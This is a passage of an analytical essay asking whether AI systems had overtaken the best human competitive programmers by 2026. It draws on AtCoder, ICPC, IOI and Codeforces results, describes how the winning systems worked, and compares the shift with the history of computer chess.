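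ALE-Agent had its language models write many programs at once. It tested them, summarized what had worked and fed the summaries into the next round of programs. In four hours it made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or about 20 a minute. This cost about $1,300 in total, including about $1,000 for the models. Unlike OpenAI's system in Baku, ALE-Agent relied on models that other developers could pay to use.

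The winning program first built a plan with a greedy method, which takes whatever looks best at each step and so tends to pass over machines that help only later. ALE-Agent corrected for this with "virtual power", which means valuing a machine that is not yet running as if it were. The program then improved the plan by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps the good ones. It also accepts some bad ones, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck with a plan that no small change can improve.

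Small changes were not enough here, because switching to a different main investment means changing much of the plan at once. ALE-Agent's program therefore also removed large sections of the plan and rebuilt them with varied greedy methods. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, said that the runner-up, yosupo, had also used large changes, and that the greedy rebuilding seemed to have given ALE-Agent its advantage. The agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took the lead. It then competed closely with yosupo and stayed ahead from about two and a half hours onward.

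The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had expected language models to do badly because he thought a good greedy method required insight gained by experiment, and the result stunned him. After reading the agent's logs, he concluded that people had still done better on the greedy part. ALE-Agent had won through a huge amount of trial and error, which led it to a form of annealing he had not anticipated. This supports Weil's side, since the best program wins a contest regardless of how its author arrived at it.

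Sakana AI cautioned that AI "does not always rival or surpass top humans" and noted that this was ALE-Agent's first win after a series of contests. Those contests gave it a rating of 2592, which would place it 66th among AtCoder's active heuristic contestants. The rating probably understates how good the agent was by December, because it includes results from earlier versions. But a contestant ranked around 66th can win a single four-hour contest without being the best in the world, and ALE-Agent had not yet shown that it could win regularly.

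## Which contests count, and whether the lead lasted

People who agree on every result from 2025 can still disagree about Weil's forecast, because they differ over whom AI had to beat, how often, and whether a match between a student at a keyboard and a system running on hundreds of chips can be fair. The 2026 contests settle some of these questions. In July, an OpenAI system competed against the world's best individual programmers in both kinds of contest and won both.

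### Student teams and the best individuals

OpenAI's perfect score at the 2025 ICPC World Finals put its system ahead of 139 teams of three. Teammates have 15 hours of thinking time between them, but they share one computer and so get only five hours at the keyboard, which limits their advantage over a single competitor. Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human*, wondered whether people find the format especially hard because they solve hard problems better alone than together.

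Romero also wrote that at least a few dozen people were still ahead of the best models on Codeforces that September. He gave no source for the number and describes himself as a bad coder, so the figure is only an impression. His distinction between teams and individuals is still sound, because Weil's evidence was a ranking of individuals. The ICPC also admits only students, which excludes many of the strongest competitors.

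The system's perfect score at the ICPC means that the problems were too easy to find its limit, though Weil's defenders can answer that nobody can beat a perfect score. The result shows that AI had passed the best student teams, but not how it compared with the best individuals. AtCoder's algorithm final had harder problems and a stronger field and could have answered that in 2025, but OpenAI apparently did not enter.

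### One win or a run of wins

Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's model in the heuristic final of July 2025. He cautioned afterwards that a single contest cannot support a firm conclusion, according to *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*, a profile in a Korean financial newspaper (홍, 2026). The same caution applies to the contests AI won later that year.

Requiring AI to win every contest would be too strict, since even the best human doesn't. Under the Codeforces rating formula, if a contestant is rated 200 points above each of 12 rivals in a final, each rival has about a 24% chance of finishing ahead, so on average about three of them will. With an 800-point lead, each rival's chance falls to about 1%, and the contestant wins at least 88% of such finals. Weil's "better than humans" requires only the smaller lead, while his "no going back" suggests something closer to the larger one.

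It also matters whether "AI" means one system or all of them. By the end of 2025, AI had won an algorithmic contest and a heuristic one, but with different systems from different companies, and ALE-Agent's heuristic win came in a regular contest, not a final. Counting any system's win seems fair up to a point, because the human side is also represented by whoever does best on the day, but it makes AI's defeats easy to overlook. AI lost to top humans in July and August and won in September and December, an order that helps Weil's case because it looks more like improvement than luck.

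### The AtCoder finals of July 2026

OpenAI entered both divisions of the next AtCoder World Tour Finals. The heuristic final was held first and was much longer than the previous year's ten-hour contest. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* describes a two-day contest with one problem and no submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second.

Understanding AI reports that the organizers had chosen a problem designed to help the humans, who still lost. Dębiak wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". He roughly guessed that people would have needed a few more days of work, or longer, to catch up. The overnight rule stopped submissions but not work, so an AI system could have gained ten hours on competitors who slept. That might explain part of the margin, but hardly several days of it.

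The algorithm final followed the next day and lasted seven hours. OpenAI's system solved all five problems for 8,300 points, and the best of the 12 humans, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300. The Decoder reports that no human solved problem C or E. Given AtCoder's published point values, tour1st can only have reached 4,300 by solving A, B and D.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | tour1st |
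|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved | solved |
| B | 900 | solved | solved |
| C | 1,500 | solved | not solved |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved |
| E | 2,500 | solved after D | not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

The final score makes the contest look more one-sided than it was. Two hours in, the system had failed several times on problems D and E, which Dębiak considered unusually hard even for AtCoder. If it had solved neither, it would have finished with 3,300 points, behind tour1st. Solving D raised its score to 5,800, more than any human would reach, so it had effectively won with about four hours left. Dębiak observed that AI had moved past the stage where it solved a problem either quickly or not at all.

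The system also still struggled with different problems than people did. None of the 12 finalists solved problem C, which the system seems to have solved within about an hour. The system was stuck for three hours on problem D, which at least one person solved.

At the ceremony, the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division. These wins meet the stricter standards that the 2025 results did not, because one company's AI beat top individuals in both kinds of contest within a few days. The wins came more than six months after Weil's deadline.

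### Parallel attempts and computing power

Some people would discount all these wins because the human contestants and the AI systems did not have the same resources. An AI system can try hundreds of ideas at once, while a person works on one at a time, and Dębiak named this as one of AI's strengths. Romero suspected that GPT-5 had been a "brute-force serendipity generator" at the ICPC and that the experimental model had done the real reasoning. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said only that the system that won in July 2026 was a model with a small program around it to scale up test-time compute, and that it had no internet access.

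The chipmaker Nvidia has been more open. Its researchers ran a system during the IOI of August 2026, before the problems were public. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 out of 600. The best student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (Global Times, 2026). Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier AI system that outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set.

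The system worked under the students' limits: two five-hour sessions with three problems each, no internet, and the usual 50 submissions per problem. It was not an official entrant, however, and nobody from the olympiad supervised the run. For each problem it went through five rounds:

1. The model wrote 200 candidate programs in parallel.
2. Software grouped the programs by similarity and picked ten that differed from one another.
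3. The system submitted those ten and learned how many points each had earned on each part of the problem.
4. The model received the scores and three of the earlier programs, and used them to write the next 200.

In the last round, it wrote 1,000 candidate programs instead of 200 and tested them on inputs it had generated before choosing the final ten. In total, it wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem, using up to 760 Nvidia GB300 chips.

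On the 2025 olympiad problems, all this computing raised the average score of a general-purpose version of the model from 304 points with a single answer per problem to 502 with the five rounds. The gold-medal line was 438.3. For the live run, the researchers accepted a weaker model in exchange for more attempts. They stored its parameters at lower precision, which cut its single-answer score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but let each chip generate text 3.7 times as fast.

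After the olympiad, they ran a simpler version of the procedure five more times on the same problems. The runs averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the worst would have finished just behind Xu. Nvidia's system was probably better than the best student at this olympiad, but not by enough to win every time. Beating secondary-school students is also weaker evidence for Weil's forecast than beating AtCoder's finalists.

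Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that their system and the students had equal limits on time and submissions but not equal resources. The same is true of every other AI result in these contests. The difference in computing matters a great deal to somebody who wants to know how good a single chatbot answer is. But Weil's forecast was about who is better at contests, and the rank he quoted for o3 depended on more than a thousand candidate solutions per problem, so it would be odd to accept that rank as the starting point and reject a win achieved in the same way.

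### Models that anyone can use

Another complaint is that the winning systems were not available to the public. That complaint is much weaker now, because Minaiev compared the model behind the July win to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release.

By November, released models could solve at least some problems that nearly all top competitors could not. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, describes a test using a problem that only one of 519 contestants solved in a Codeforces round on 21 November. Two players, each with pieces of various sizes, take turns crashing one of their own pieces into one of the opponent's. This removes the smaller piece, or both if they are equal, and the program has to work out who wins. The testers gave the problem to each model once, with no internet access and no follow-up questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra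 returned a program after 12 and a half minutes and Google's Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half.

Both models had found the same rule. The player whose biggest piece is larger wins, and if the biggest pieces are equal, the player with more pieces of that size wins. The rest of the position matters only when those counts also match.

The article's title compares GPT's 12 minutes with the 109 minutes on the clock when the human winner solved the problem. The comparison is unfair to him because he spent most of that time on other problems. He spent about 39 minutes on this one, after finishing an easier version of it. The testers also checked the programs on their own computers rather than on Codeforces. The programs gave the same answers as a slow but reliable method on 10,000 small cases, and the same answers as each other on six large ones, so they were probably correct, but this is not certain.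 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had to work without tools in its first attempt, returned a command to test its guess instead of a solution. One problem, which the testers may have picked because it was so hard for people, is not enough to determine who would win whole contests. But the result shows that by late 2026 this level of skill was no longer limited to unreleased systems.

### When the lead changed hands

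Minaiev said that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of the 2026 algorithm problems. There were five, so its January system would have solved two at most. If those were among the three easier problems, it would have scored no more than 2,400 points, against tour1st's 4,300. This suggests that AI took the lead in AtCoder's format in roughly the first half of 2026.

The remark is one insider's judgement, paraphrased by The Decoder, and "six months" is a round number. The problems were also unusual. Minaiev said that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that the July system usually solved everything in earlier contests in under an hour. A system that would have failed on the 2026 problems in January might have done much better on an ordinary set. The remark therefore does not show that AI would have lost every algorithmic contest at the end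 of 2025, but it makes it hard to argue that AI was then ahead of the best individuals on the hardest problems, where the best humans had always been strongest.

The ICPC finals could have provided another comparison between the two years. The 2026 finals were scheduled for 15 to 20 November, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, but no AI company appears to have announced a result from them by early December.

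### What chess suggests about "forever"

Weil said computers had overtaken people at chess 15 years earlier, which would be about 2010. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997, but computers did not take a permanent lead that year. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz, and in 2003 Kasparov drew matches with Deep Junior and X3D Fritz.

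Chess historians often cite Ruslan Ponomariov's win against Fritz in November 2005 as the last human win over a top program under normal tournament conditions. A year later Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. The event closest to Weil's date is from 2009, when a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten. So chess has one date for the computer's first match win over a champion, another about eight years later for the last human win, and a third for when the computer no longer needed special hardware.

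Competitive programming has gone through similar stages much faster. The ICPC result of September 2025 resembles Deep Blue's win because AI came first at a famous event while strong people could still beat it elsewhere. If Minaiev was right, some of them could still have done so in January. Understanding AI judged that the AtCoder finals, held ten months after the ICPC result, were probably humans' last realistic chance to win a programming contest against top AI models. That is also a forecast, but the olympiad in August and the Codeforces problem in November are both consistent with it, and models are still improving much faster than people can.

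Romero's essay adds a stricter test, also taken from chess. Romero calls a system "superhuman" if it beats the best people, and "ultrahuman" if it beats even people who have the best tools, including AI, so that adding a human partner only makes it worse. In September 2025, Romero classed coding as superhuman and chess as ultrahuman. The contests described here matched people against AI, so they do not show whether a top programmer working with a model would still do better than the model alone.

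By early 2026 Weil was leading OpenAI's science team. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*, he predicted that 2026 would be for science "what 2025 was for software engineering". He meant that programmers who used AI at the start of 2025 were early adopters, and that a year later those who did not were falling behind. This is a judgement about how people work, not about who wins contests. Altman responded to the July 2025 defeat in Tokyo with a short message congratulating Dębiak, 홍 reports.
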